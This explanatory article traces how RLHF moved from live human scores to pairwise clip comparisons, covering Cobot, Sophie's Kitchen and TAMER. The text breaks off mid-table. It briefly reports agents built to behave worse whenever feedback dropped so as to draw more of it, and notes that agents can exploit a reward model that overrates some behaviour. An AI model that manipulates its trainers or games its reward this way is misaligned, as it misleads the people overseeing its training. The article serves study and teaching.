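# Why deep reinforcement learning moved from live human scores to pairwise comparisons

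## How an agent learns from a person's feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and usually a programmer writes the rule that produces it. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule, though people can tell good behaviour from bad when they see it. Since about 2000, researchers have tried to use that judgement instead of a written rule. At first they mostly had a person watch the agent and reward or punish it as it acted. Since 2017, researchers who train deep neural networks with human feedback have mostly shown people two recordings and asked which is better.

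Live scores gave way to comparisons because people score inconsistently and because live scoring ties a person to the agent for as long as it learns. Comparing recorded clips eased both problems. But when researchers brought comparisons into deep learning, they also changed when people judged, how much behaviour they judged at a time and how the judgements were used afterwards, so the improvement can't all be attributed to comparison.

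### Reward, return and policy

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from the kitchen. The state describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the cup are and whether the gripper is holding the cup. An action is what the robot does next, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. The programmer sets the reward at 1 when the robot hands over the cup and 0 at every other step.

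The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9 and the robot hands over the cup on its fifth action, the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it wanders and needs ten actions, the return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The direct route has the higher return, so the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards it. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so every move the robot could make in the hallway has a return of 0.

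Designers who write the reward themselves rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that designers who took the reward from a live trainer generally set it lower, in one case to 0. That makes sense if the trainer is already looking ahead, since someone who rewards the robot for turning towards the kitchen has done part of the planning for it.

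### Why a person makes an awkward reward function

Standard algorithms are designed for a numerical reward from a source that applies the same standard throughout training and never tires. A reward function written in code easily meets these requirements.

The standard a person uses to score an agent changes with how the agent has been behaving. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves, but they had not tested the idea. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. After every step the trainer moved a slider, which the researchers coded from −50 (punishment) to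 50 (reward). The dog was actually following a script. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the trainer's group, and in the third round every dog took the same passable route. The first step of that route received a median score of 24 from people who had watched a bad dog, −23.5 from those who had watched a passable dog, and −18 from those who had watched a good dog.

Individual answers varied a lot, but carelessness probably doesn't explain the change of sign. Praising a dog for a mediocre walk is sensible teaching if it behaved badly before. But if an algorithm treats these scores as a fixed reward function, the same step counts as both good and bad. The result also makes the distinction between scores and comparisons less clear, because these trainers were comparing too, with the dog's earlier behaviour as an unstated baseline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning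 from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) counts this in favour of pairwise comparisons, because the researcher can control the baseline when the trainer sees both items.

Live scoring also requires a person to watch for a very long time. Deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive". The agents in that paper took 50 million steps to learn an Atari video game. At 15 steps a second, the speed of the clips shown to people, watching every step would take more than 900 hours per game. If the agent needs a score before it can learn from a step, it also spends much of its time waiting.

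Live trainers tend to give less feedback as a session goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue or a deliberate easing off once the agent has learned the behavior, so silence is hard to interpret. Even an alert trainer's feedback is late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in MacGlashan and colleagues' demonstration made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made about 6 to 24 further decisions by the time a reward arrived. Working out which decision the trainer meant to reward is the problem of credit assignment.

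Numerical scores are also hard to give consistently, because a trainer has no fixed standard for what a 7 means. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that scores carry more information than comparisons, but lists poor calibration, disagreement between annotators and sensitivity to the order of the examples among their faults. It is less clear how much this harms the agent. A survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describes a 2011 experiment in which policies got worse as the trainer's feedback became less consistent. However, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study in which eight people rated an agent's behaviour. They often gave different ratings to attempts that the task's own reward function scored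 about equally, yet agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. This suggests that a method designed for inconsistent scores can tolerate a good deal of inconsistency.

### Two keys or two clips

In interactive shaping, a person teaches an agent by watching it act and rewarding or punishing it on the spot. The term comes from animal training, where the trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. Knox and Stone (2009) published the instructions they gave their trainers, which show what the work was like.

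One group of people taught a program to play Tetris. They pressed "p" for positive reinforcement and "n" for negative, and pressed a key several times to make the feedback stronger. While one piece was falling, they could give feedback on where the previous piece had landed, or give none. They practised for about ten minutes and then trained the program for about fifteen. A second group trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. They were told to press the key immediately after the behaviour they were judging, and not to reward a move they expected before it happened. They first drove the car themselves until they knew what a fast run looked like, because the researchers worried that they would otherwise be satisfied with a car that got out slowly.

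The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues compared short clips of an agent instead of scoring it live. They signed up for a slot and viewed the clips in pairs on a web page, each clip one or two seconds long. The left and right arrow keys chose the better clip, the up arrow declared a tie and the down arrow meant "can't tell". Answers took three to five seconds on average, and a contractor might compare several hundred or several thousand pairs. Nobody had to react in time, because the clips stayed on the page if the contractor looked away.

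The two sets of instructions also differ in how specific they are. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers to reward the moves they approved of, while the 2017 contractors had a written standard for each task. For a one-legged hopping robot, they were to choose the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and use height to break a near tie. They were to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Rules like these would probably make scores more consistent too, so some of the consistency that people associate with comparisons may come from clear instructions.

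### The reward model

An agent needs more than a set of judged clips to choose its next action, so researchers fit a reward model. This is a function that takes in a situation and an action and predicts, as a number, how good a person would find them. Fitting it is ordinary supervised learning, in which people judge some examples and the researchers adjust the model until its output agrees with the judgements.

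A model can be trained to predict scores directly, but comparisons don't give it a number to predict. The model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip, and training pushes the total for the preferred clip above the total for the other. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the totals into a probability of being preferred. Because only the gap matters, adding 5 to the predicted reward at every step wouldn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so researchers have to set the zero point and scale of a learned reward themselves.

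If a trainer has judged two hundred clips of the cup-fetching robot, the model may learn from them that a cup held level is good and a cup tipped over the carpet is bad. A simulated copy of the robot can then make ten thousand attempts overnight without the trainer, because the model supplies a reward at every step. The next day the trainer judges some new clips and the researchers refit the model. The new clips matter because the model's predictions can be wrong, and an agent that happens to find behaviour the model overrates will learn to do more of it.

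A reward model can let a few hours of human judgement guide hundreds of hours of practice. It can be trained on live feedback as well as on comparisons. In 2009, Knox and Stone fitted one to a trainer's live key presses in a system called TAMER, and their agent could keep using it to choose actions after the trainer had left.

### Four things that can change separately

The move from the Tetris keys to the paired clips involved four changes:

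- **Form:** whether the person gives a score or compares one behaviour with another.
- **Timing:** whether the person judges while the agent is acting or afterwards, from a recording.
- **Unit:** how much behaviour one judgement covers, from a single action to a complete attempt.
- **Use:** whether the feedback rewards the agent directly or goes into a reward model on which the agent can train alone.

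Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) make similar distinctions in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, sorting feedback along nine dimensions. They treat three things separately: whether a judgement is absolute or relative, how long the judged behaviour is, and whether the person volunteers an opinion or answers a query. Kaufmann and colleagues focus more on how feedback is used. They see the key to making it practical as an arrangement in which the agent never has to wait for a person and the person need not be there all the time.

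Researchers have tried many of the possible combinations. Some early work on preferences compared single actions rather than clips. In GUIDE, a recent live-feedback method that *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes and builds on, a person scores the agent on a continuous scale while watching it, and a reward model takes over when the person leaves. A trainer can also score a finished piece of work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on language-model training, gives the example of marking a single answer from 1 to 5, but says the common practice is to train on rankings.

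| Case | Form | Timing | Unit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris trainers (Knox and Stone) | Score | Live | One placed piece | Model of the trainer's scores, which picks the next move |
| Contractors (Christiano and colleagues) | Comparison | Recorded | Clip of 1–2 seconds | Reward model for unobserved practice |
| GUIDE (as in *Pref-GUIDE*) | Score | Live | Stretch of behaviour | Direct reward at first, reward model later |
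| Five-point marks (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) | Score | Recorded | Whole answer | Often extra data alongside rankings |

If live trainers drift or lose interest, that counts against live scoring, but it may be only weak evidence against scoring a recording. If a method needs very little human time, the saving may come from the reward model, in which case a method that uses scores could save time the same way. Comparisons also have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that watching two clips and choosing between them may take more time or thought than judging one, and each choice gives the reward model rather little information.

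Two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, two years after TAMER, and research on comparisons and live scores continued side by side for most of the following decade. In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues published a new method for learning from live feedback, and Christiano and colleagues published theirs for comparisons. Other researchers soon adapted live scoring to deep networks, and work on it continues. After 2017, however, pairwise comparison became the default in deep reinforcement learning. It is now so common that, as Metz and colleagues observe, many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, to mean learning from preferences alone.

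## Cobot, 2000: chat users who stopped giving rewards

In 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs let the users of an online chat community train a program called Cobot by rewarding and punishing it. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls Cobot the first software agent to learn from both human reward and human punishment. Cobot learned what its keenest trainers wanted, but its average reward fell over the five-month experiment. The researchers attributed the decline to some users growing bored and others no longer giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wanted.

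### A program in the Living Room

The community was LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move between the rooms of a mansion and see what others in the same room type. If a user types "comfort Buster", the others read that she comforts Buster. Users call such commands verbs and often invent new ones.

Cobot connected like any human user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, where there were usually between five and twenty people. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how it became popular by answering questions about people's social lives, such as whom they talked to most. When it began doing this, the share of events in the room that users directed at it rose from about 3 in every 1,000 to more than 50. But Cobot only responded to people, and the researchers wanted it to start conversations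 too. They didn't think they could write rules for when a remark would be welcome, so they turned to reinforcement learning.

Every few minutes, Cobot now picked one of nine actions:

- It could stay silent.
- It could start a topic in four ways, by announcing that it wanted to discuss sports, announcing that it wanted to discuss politics, or quoting a sentence from the sports or the politics pages of the *Boston Globe*.
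- It could start a "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which one person announces a feeling and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot had two versions, one built on a noun from recent conversation and one on a verb phrase.
- It could comment on the mood of the room, for example "It sure is quiet".
- It could introduce two users whom it had never seen interact.

The researchers used a private trial with a few friendly users to set how often Cobot spoke, because people in LambdaMOO had little patience for automated chatter. Speaking less often limited how much Cobot could learn, since it gave people less to judge.

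### Rewards, punishments and hugs

Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, which sent Cobot a positive or negative number. Cobot also counted some verbs, such as "hug" and "spank", that users had directed at it to show approval or disapproval long before it could learn from them. The researchers gave these verbs less weight than the explicit commands, perhaps because a hug in a chat room can mean many things. If a user rewarded the same action several times, the numbers added up.

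Cobot credited all feedback to its most recent learned action. If it started a roll call at 9:00 and commented on the room at 9:04, a hug at 9:05 counted for the comment, even if the user meant it for the roll call. The learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions, as reinforcement learning normally does.

Cobot's actions were minutes apart, so a trainer's reaction time mattered much less than it does for a fast-moving robot, but Cobot had a different credit assignment problem. It still answered questions and returned hugs as it had before the experiment, and these replies were not among the nine actions. When a user rewarded a witty reply, the reward was therefore credited to whatever Cobot had last chosen to do on its own initiative, which might have been to stay silent. Isbell and colleagues treated such feedback as noise.

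### A separate value function for each user

A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from each action in each state. Cobot learned a separate value function for each user from that user's feedback alone, and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies for the people in the room.

The researchers gave each user a separate value function, partly because people wanted different things. A single function would have had to track which of roughly 250 users were present, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each user added. Cobot received fewer than 700 pieces of training data a month, far too few to learn about so many situations. It also had to learn quickly, because users would lose interest if their training had no visible effect. Finally, the researchers expected a few people to do much of the training and didn't want them to control how Cobot behaved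 towards everyone else.

The Cobot paper refers to Shelton (2000), *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, for its method of combining policies. Shelton imagined an entertainment system that chooses television programmes for a household, with a dial on which each resident can reward it. One resident's rewards aren't comparable with another's, so someone who habitually gives rewards twice as large shouldn't have twice the say. But rewards from the same resident are comparable, so they show which policies that resident prefers. Shelton's method estimates these preferences and gives each person present an equal share of the vote. Researchers were therefore already turning live scores into preferences in 2000, because people don't share a common scale.

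### Five months of feedback

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, report on the period from 10 May to 10 October 2000. Cobot took 63,123 actions, about one every three and a half minutes. Of these, 3,171 drew at least one reward or punishment, which the researchers counted as a feedback event:

3,171 / 63,123 ≈ 0.05

About 95% of Cobot's actions drew no response. Some of this was unavoidable, because users couldn't see when Cobot chose to stay silent. If it had chosen evenly among its nine actions, it would have stayed silent about 11% of the time.

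Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 gave 20 feedback events or fewer and 15 gave 50 or more. One user, whom the researchers call User M, gave 594, or about 19% of the total. Another active user, User S, gave 69. Together the 15 most active users must have given at least 1,313 events, around two fifths of the total. Volunteer feedback is still scarce in chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes users' heart-emoji reactions as "inherently sparse".

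### What the keenest trainers taught Cobot

User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for User M chose them with probability 0.99. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room. The policy for User S chose these with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 if every action had been equally likely.

The researchers also used entropy to measure how varied each policy was. An even choice among nine actions has an entropy of 2.2, and always taking the same action has an entropy of 0. User S's policy scored 1.93, so Cobot would still often take other actions. User M's scored 0.03, so low that Cobot must have settled almost entirely on one of its two kinds of roll call.

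When User M arrived, these policies shifted Cobot's actions strongly towards the ones User M had rewarded, and Cobot's mix of actions became more even again when User M left. For a few people, Cobot also learned preferences that depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had just been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and seemed to want different behaviour there than in the Living Room.

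For the vast majority of trainers, however, the learned policy still chose almost evenly among the nine actions. These trainers may have had no strong preferences, or they may have given too little feedback for Cobot to detect any. A user who gave 20 feedback events averaged only about two per action.

### Why the average reward fell

A rising average reward is the usual sign that reinforcement learning is working. Isbell and colleagues plotted Cobot's cumulative average reward per action, and it fell. They also plotted the amount of feedback, counting punishments the same as rewards. That fell too, so users were giving less feedback overall and had not simply switched from rewards to punishments. The same happened with Users M and S, even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

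The researchers gave two explanations. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so a feature that amused them at first could later annoy them. The researchers based this on their experience of the community and admitted that it was hard to quantify. They also thought that once Cobot behaved as users wished, those users saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. Users M and S were their main evidence for this second explanation.

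The pattern fits, but it could have other causes. Users M and S may have tired of training Cobot or visited the Living Room less often. The averages appear to cover all of Cobot's actions, including those it took while these users were away, so fewer visits would also have lowered the averages.

Later experiments make the second explanation more plausible. *How Humans Teach Agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) found that people can give less feedback as training goes on, and that mistakes by the agent can prompt them to give more. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have tried to exploit this by having an agent deliberately behave worse whenever feedback dropped, and that the agent got more feedback but performed worse.

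A satisfied user can look like a dissatisfied one. Suppose a user loves roll calls and finds remarks about sports mildly amusing. In the first month, the agent tries both equally and learns that the user likes roll calls, so in the second month it makes only roll calls. The user is now content and rarely rewards it. The agent counts each reward as 1 and silence as 0, so it records mostly zeros, as it might with a dissatisfied user.

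| | Roll calls made | Roll calls rewarded | Sports remarks made | Sports remarks rewarded | Average reward per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Second month | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Average reward has dropped by more than four fifths, although the agent now does only what the user likes best. The agent may also unlearn the right behaviour. Over the two months, roll calls have earned 12 rewards in 50 attempts, an average of 0.24, while sports remarks still have their first-month average of 0.30. An agent that chose its actions by these averages would go back to talking about sports.

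Cobot used a more complicated algorithm than this, and at the end of the experiment it strongly preferred roll calls when User M was present. So the experiment shows that average reward was a misleading measure of success, but not that the lack of rewards made Cobot forget what it had learned.

Without that measure, the researchers judged success by whether the learned policies matched the rewards people had given. The close match for Users M and S shows that Cobot learned from feedback, but not that people enjoyed its company more as a result. The researchers didn't compare Cobot with a version that chose its actions at random, or with one that learned a single value function for everyone. Some users complained that Cobot filled the room with noise, but its older abilities remained switched on throughout, so the complaints can't be attributed to the learned actions. The researchers also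 acknowledged that nobody could repeat the experiment, since it depended on one community of people at one time. In 2000 they called their results "preliminary but compelling", which seems fair only for the few dedicated trainers.

### What a silent trainer means

If an agent ignored the actions that drew no response instead of counting them as zero, it couldn't tell whether the user preferred roll calls or sports remarks. Every response in the example was a reward, so both would average exactly 1.

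People also mean different things by silence. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Of 227 trainers, 125 usually rewarded correct moves and stayed silent about wrong ones, so their silence was mild criticism. Another 6 usually punished wrong moves and stayed silent about correct ones, so their silence was approval. Of the rest, 93 usually responded to both and 3 rarely responded to either. Later studies of live reward examined the positive bias shown by the first group.

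Loftin and colleagues built a learner that used a trainer's explicit feedback to infer what that trainer meant by silence. It learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a similar learner that ignored silence. In an earlier round, they tested two learners that averaged feedback as numbers. One counted silence as zero, as they understood Cobot to do, and succeeded in 19% of sessions. The other ignored silence and succeeded in 17%. A third learner also ignored silence but treated each reward or punishment as fallible evidence about which move was correct, and it succeeded in 53%. How an agent interprets the feedback it receives can therefore matter at least as much as how it interprets silence.

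People also withhold judgement when the behaviour is recorded. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) showed 26 people videos of Pac-Man that paused after each move for them to judge. They still gave no judgement 30% of the time. An agent learned better when it treated silence as approval, even when the researchers had told people that silence would count as criticism. But the recorded moves were better than random ones, so approving by default was bound to help. If the player in the videos had been worse, the same assumption might have done harm.

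These trainers, like Cobot's, could choose whether to respond. The contractors who compared clips in 2017 had to answer each query, even if only with "can't tell", so their answers didn't leave the same kind of gap. Requiring a score for every clip would avoid the gap too. The lack of responses to Cobot is therefore an argument against relying on volunteered feedback, whether scores or comparisons.

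## Sophie's Kitchen, 2006: how people use a reward signal

Cobot treated every reward as feedback on something it had already done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab tested whether people use rewards that way. They asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Many of them also used rewards to point out what Sophie should do next, and some may have used them as encouragement. When a later version gave trainers a separate way to direct the robot's attention, Sophie learned the task in less than half as many actions.

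### Learning to bake a cake

Sophie was a robot character in a computer game, standing between a shelf, a table and an oven. The shelf held flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The robot could turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and it could hold only one object at a time. It had to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. One successful sequence takes 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt and returned everything to the shelf.

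Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. For each action in each state, the program stores its estimate of the return as a number called the Q-value. After every action, it moves that number part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action now available. With the settings used for Sophie, the rule was:

new Q = old Q + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best next Q − old Q)

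Actions with higher Q-values then become more likely.

The trainer sent rewards with a vertical bar on the screen. The bar turned green when the trainer dragged the mouse up and red when they dragged it down, and releasing the button sent a number between −1 and 1. Sophie kept acting while the trainer did this. The game also gave rewards, including −1 for a disaster and −0.04 for every other step that didn't reach the goal.

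Trainers could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. This made no difference to the learning algorithm. The researchers included it to find out what people were trying to communicate.

The researchers told participants that they could give Sophie feedback but not instructions. Participants trained the robot for as long as they liked, and their pay depended partly on how well it then baked alone. The game logged every action and reward, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they weren't all novices. All but one succeeded in training Sophie, though the game's own rewards must have helped.

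### Rewards for the next action

Object rewards meant purely as feedback would go to the object Sophie had just used. For 8 of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of their object rewards did. In the interviews, many people said they were indicating which object Sophie should use next or should avoid.

The researchers then looked for rewards that were unlikely to be feedback. The bowl and tray both start on the shelf, so Sophie has achieved nothing when either sits there empty. Yet 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or tray while Sophie was facing the shelf, apparently to tell her to pick it up.

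Q-learning has no way to interpret such a message, because it credits each reward to the action before it. Suppose that all the Q-values are 0, and Sophie picks up the spoon and puts it back on the shelf. The trainer wants Sophie to take the bowl next, so he clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of 1. The program credits this to putting down the spoon. Leaving out the small penalty for each step, the new Q-value of that action is:

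0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

The Q-value of picking up the bowl is still 0. If Sophie happens to pick up the spoon again, that action gains value too, even without a reward, because it leads to a state in which a valuable action is available:

0 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.75 × 0.3 − 0) ≈ 0.07

The trainer asked for the bowl but made Sophie more likely to pick up the spoon, because picking up the spoon now has a higher Q-value than picking up the bowl when everything is back on the shelf.

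An algorithm can allow for a trainer's slow reactions by spreading the credit for each reward over several recent actions, but that doesn't help if the trainer means the reward for an action that hasn't happened yet.

We probably can't tell from the experiment how common anticipatory rewards are. The instructions explained a click on an object as "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about", which some people could easily have taken as a way to direct her attention. When a reward had no object attached, the researchers had no comparable clue to what the person meant. But the habit doesn't depend on clickable objects, since Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, mention seeing it in informal tests of TAMER, whose trainers only pressed buttons.

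### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' first hypothesis, that Sophie earned more praise as she improved.

Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations. People may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent shows the effect of a punishment only when it next reaches the same state, which may be much later.

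Q-learning treats rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 as equal and opposite measures of an action's merit. If a trainer sends 0.5 to encourage a robot that is doing badly, the program raises the Q-value of whatever the robot just did. Knox and Stone later showed that generous trainers can trap an agent in a loop of rewarded actions.

This was the first experimental evidence of positive bias in people training such an agent, but it didn't show how much of the praise was undeserved. As Metz and colleagues point out, measuring a bias requires a reference to compare the feedback with, and this study had none.

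In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. The robot succeeded or nearly succeeded in half of the recordings and clearly failed in the other half. As they watched, participants pressed one key for praise and another for criticism. The ratio of positive to negative feedback averaged 1.71 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one, although the difference could be due to chance. Many participants encouraged the robot or made excuses for it, even though its movements were already recorded.

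Recording the behaviour therefore doesn't seem to remove positive bias. Comparing two recordings should remove at least the bias that applies equally to both, because a trainer who would score everything two points too high still prefers the same clip.

### Trainers who adjust to the learner

Trainers gave feedback more and more often through the first three quarters of the session, although after Cobot the researchers had expected it to decline. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and by the third quarter many were giving about one reward per action or more, whereas most of Cobot's actions had drawn no response.

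Many trainers said they gave more rewards once they concluded that their feedback was working. They also noticed that Sophie seemed to improve in sudden jumps. Q-learning looks roughly like this from outside, because much of what the agent has learned shows only when it starts again after a failure. Many people also tried object rewards early on, correctly noticed that they had no special effect, and stopped.

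The results don't necessarily conflict with Cobot's. Sophie's trainers had a definite task, a payment at stake and perhaps half an hour of work, while Cobot's users were volunteers who could lose interest over five months. The reported rise also stops at the third quarter, so we don't know whether people eased off once Sophie could bake.

Q-learning is designed for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Sophie's trainers also considered what they believed about the learner, as did the dog trainers MacGlashan and colleagues later studied. The same action could therefore get no feedback at the start of a session and a reward near the end. This timing suits Q-learning poorly because the algorithm benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

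### A separate channel for guidance

The researchers changed the game rather than telling people more firmly to reward only past actions. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's 2006 doctoral thesis, describes a version in which people still sent rewards with the left mouse button but could use the right button to draw a yellow square around an object, meaning "pay attention to this".

Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action to give the trainer time to respond. If the trainer marked an object, the program chose at random among the actions that involved it, and otherwise it chose in the usual way. In the earlier example, marking the bowl would have made Sophie do something with the bowl without changing the Q-value of putting down the spoon.

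Thomaz compared people who had this channel with people who could only send rewards. The reported statistics imply 28 players in all.

| Average per player | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 |
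| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

Guidance cut the number of actions by 55% and the number of failed attempts by 38%. Sophie also spent more of its time in states on a reasonably direct route to a cake.

The improvement may have come from keeping anticipatory messages out of the reward, from the information the new channel gave Sophie about which objects to use, or from both. Thomaz herself trained ten agents with guidance and ten without, on a slightly simpler task, always giving one reward after each action. Guidance still reduced the number of actions by 39%. Since she sent no anticipatory rewards in either condition, that reduction must have come from the extra information. The reduction was larger for ordinary players, perhaps partly because their rewards became cleaner, but their task was also harder and left more room for improvement.

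Players timed their guidance better when they could see what Sophie might do next. In an online version, the robot looked for a second at each object it was considering before it acted. Players then gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had at least three equally good options, compared with 36% for players whose Sophie didn't look around first.

Knox and colleagues applied the same idea to anticipatory reward. Their robot, Nexi, announced its next movement aloud while still carrying out the current one. The trainer had two buttons for judging the current movement and two more for judging the announced one. They compared judging an announced movement to shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street, which is useful because the child has done nothing harmful yet. They had built the system but not yet tested whether the extra buttons improved learning.

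### Punishment as a request to go back

Thomaz argued that praise fairly clearly means the action was good. Criticism can mean that the action was bad, but also that the robot should now fix the result. Ordinary Q-learning uses only the first meaning of criticism, lowering the action's Q-value and continuing from wherever the robot has ended up.

In another version of the game, a reward below −0.25 also made Sophie reverse its last action if it could. For example, if the trainer punished Sophie for picking up the eggs, it put them down again, but it couldn't take back eggs it had already added to the mixture.

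Thomaz tested this with 97 online players and a shorter recipe that left out the bowl and spoon. With the reversal, the average number of failed attempts fell from 6.9 to 4.4, and Sophie needed 21% fewer actions to bake its first cake. The total number of actions fell by 12%, which could have been due to chance. Players sent rewards through the same bar in both versions, so the improvement came from interpreting those rewards better.

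The researchers also looked for a way to separate encouragement from feedback. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a 2008 journal article by Thomaz and Breazeal, describes a version in which players could reward the robot itself as well as the state of the kitchen. This evened out the positive and negative rewards, which fits the idea that some of the surplus praise had been encouragement and that people would give it separately if they could.

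### Several messages in one number

A person could give a reward of 1 to mean "that was right", "take the bowl next" or "keep trying", but the algorithm treated all three as "that was right". Thomaz and Breazeal had already proposed a separate channel for each message in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2005), an early report with the same title as the thesis. The later experiments suggest that separate channels were a workable alternative to comparisons, at least for a small task with a person present throughout.

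Comparing recorded clips reduces the confusion because trainers can express less through a comparison than through a score. The behaviour is already over, so they can't suggest the next action, and they can't encourage the agent by praising both clips. But this also loses guidance, which was valuable in Sophie's Kitchen. A person who can see that the robot needs the bowl has to wait until a clip happens to show it picking up the bowl, and then prefer that clip.

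Guidance requires someone to be there when the agent chooses. Sophie needed a few hundred actions, so pausing before each one was practical. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps, and the same pauses would have added about 2.4 years per game.

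## TAMER and Deep TAMER: modelling a live trainer's scores

Sophie's learning algorithm was designed to maximise the rewards a person gave over time. In 2009, Knox and Stone published TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which treats those rewards as judgements of what the agent has just done. A TAMER agent fits a model that predicts the trainer's rewards, then takes whichever action the model rates highest. People used it to teach a program to play Tetris reasonably well within three games. In 2017, Deep TAMER, a version with a deep neural network, learned the Atari game Bowling from 15 minutes of live feedback. Live scores could therefore train deep networks in the same year that comparisons did, although Bowling suits the method unusually well.

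### From a key press to the next action

Someone who rewards a move in Tetris has already thought about the gap it fills or leaves behind. Knox and Stone concluded that the agent doesn't have to work out the long-term consequences of the move again. It only has to work out which move the trainer meant, and what the trainer would think of moves that nobody has judged yet. TAMER does this in three steps:

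1. **Credit assignment.** When a key press arrives, the program divides it among recent actions, according to how likely the trainer is to have meant each one.
2. **Regression.** The program adjusts a function that predicts the trainer's reward for any action in any state, so that its prediction moves closer to the reward the trainer actually gave.
3. **Action choice.** The program compares the predictions for all the actions now available and takes the action with the highest.

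When the trainer gives no score, the 2009 version of TAMER does not update its model. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer might be satisfied or might have stopped paying attention, so TAMER does not count silence as a reward of zero.

The agent doesn't need to try random actions either. If the trainer keeps punishing the action with the highest predicted score, its prediction eventually falls below another action's, and the agent tries that one instead. This works only if the trainer can recognise a bad action. An agent that has settled on an action the trainer likes will never discover a better one that the trainer doesn't know about.

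### Dividing up one key press

The Tetris program placed less than one piece a second, so it could credit each press to the previous piece. The simulated car in the valley chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to judge each one. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that the trainer was reacting to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the press, with every moment in that range equally likely. An action's credit was the share of those 0.4 seconds that it occupied.

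Suppose the trainer presses the positive key just as one of the car's actions ends:

| Time before the press | Action | Time within the range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s | Accelerate left | 0 s | 0 |
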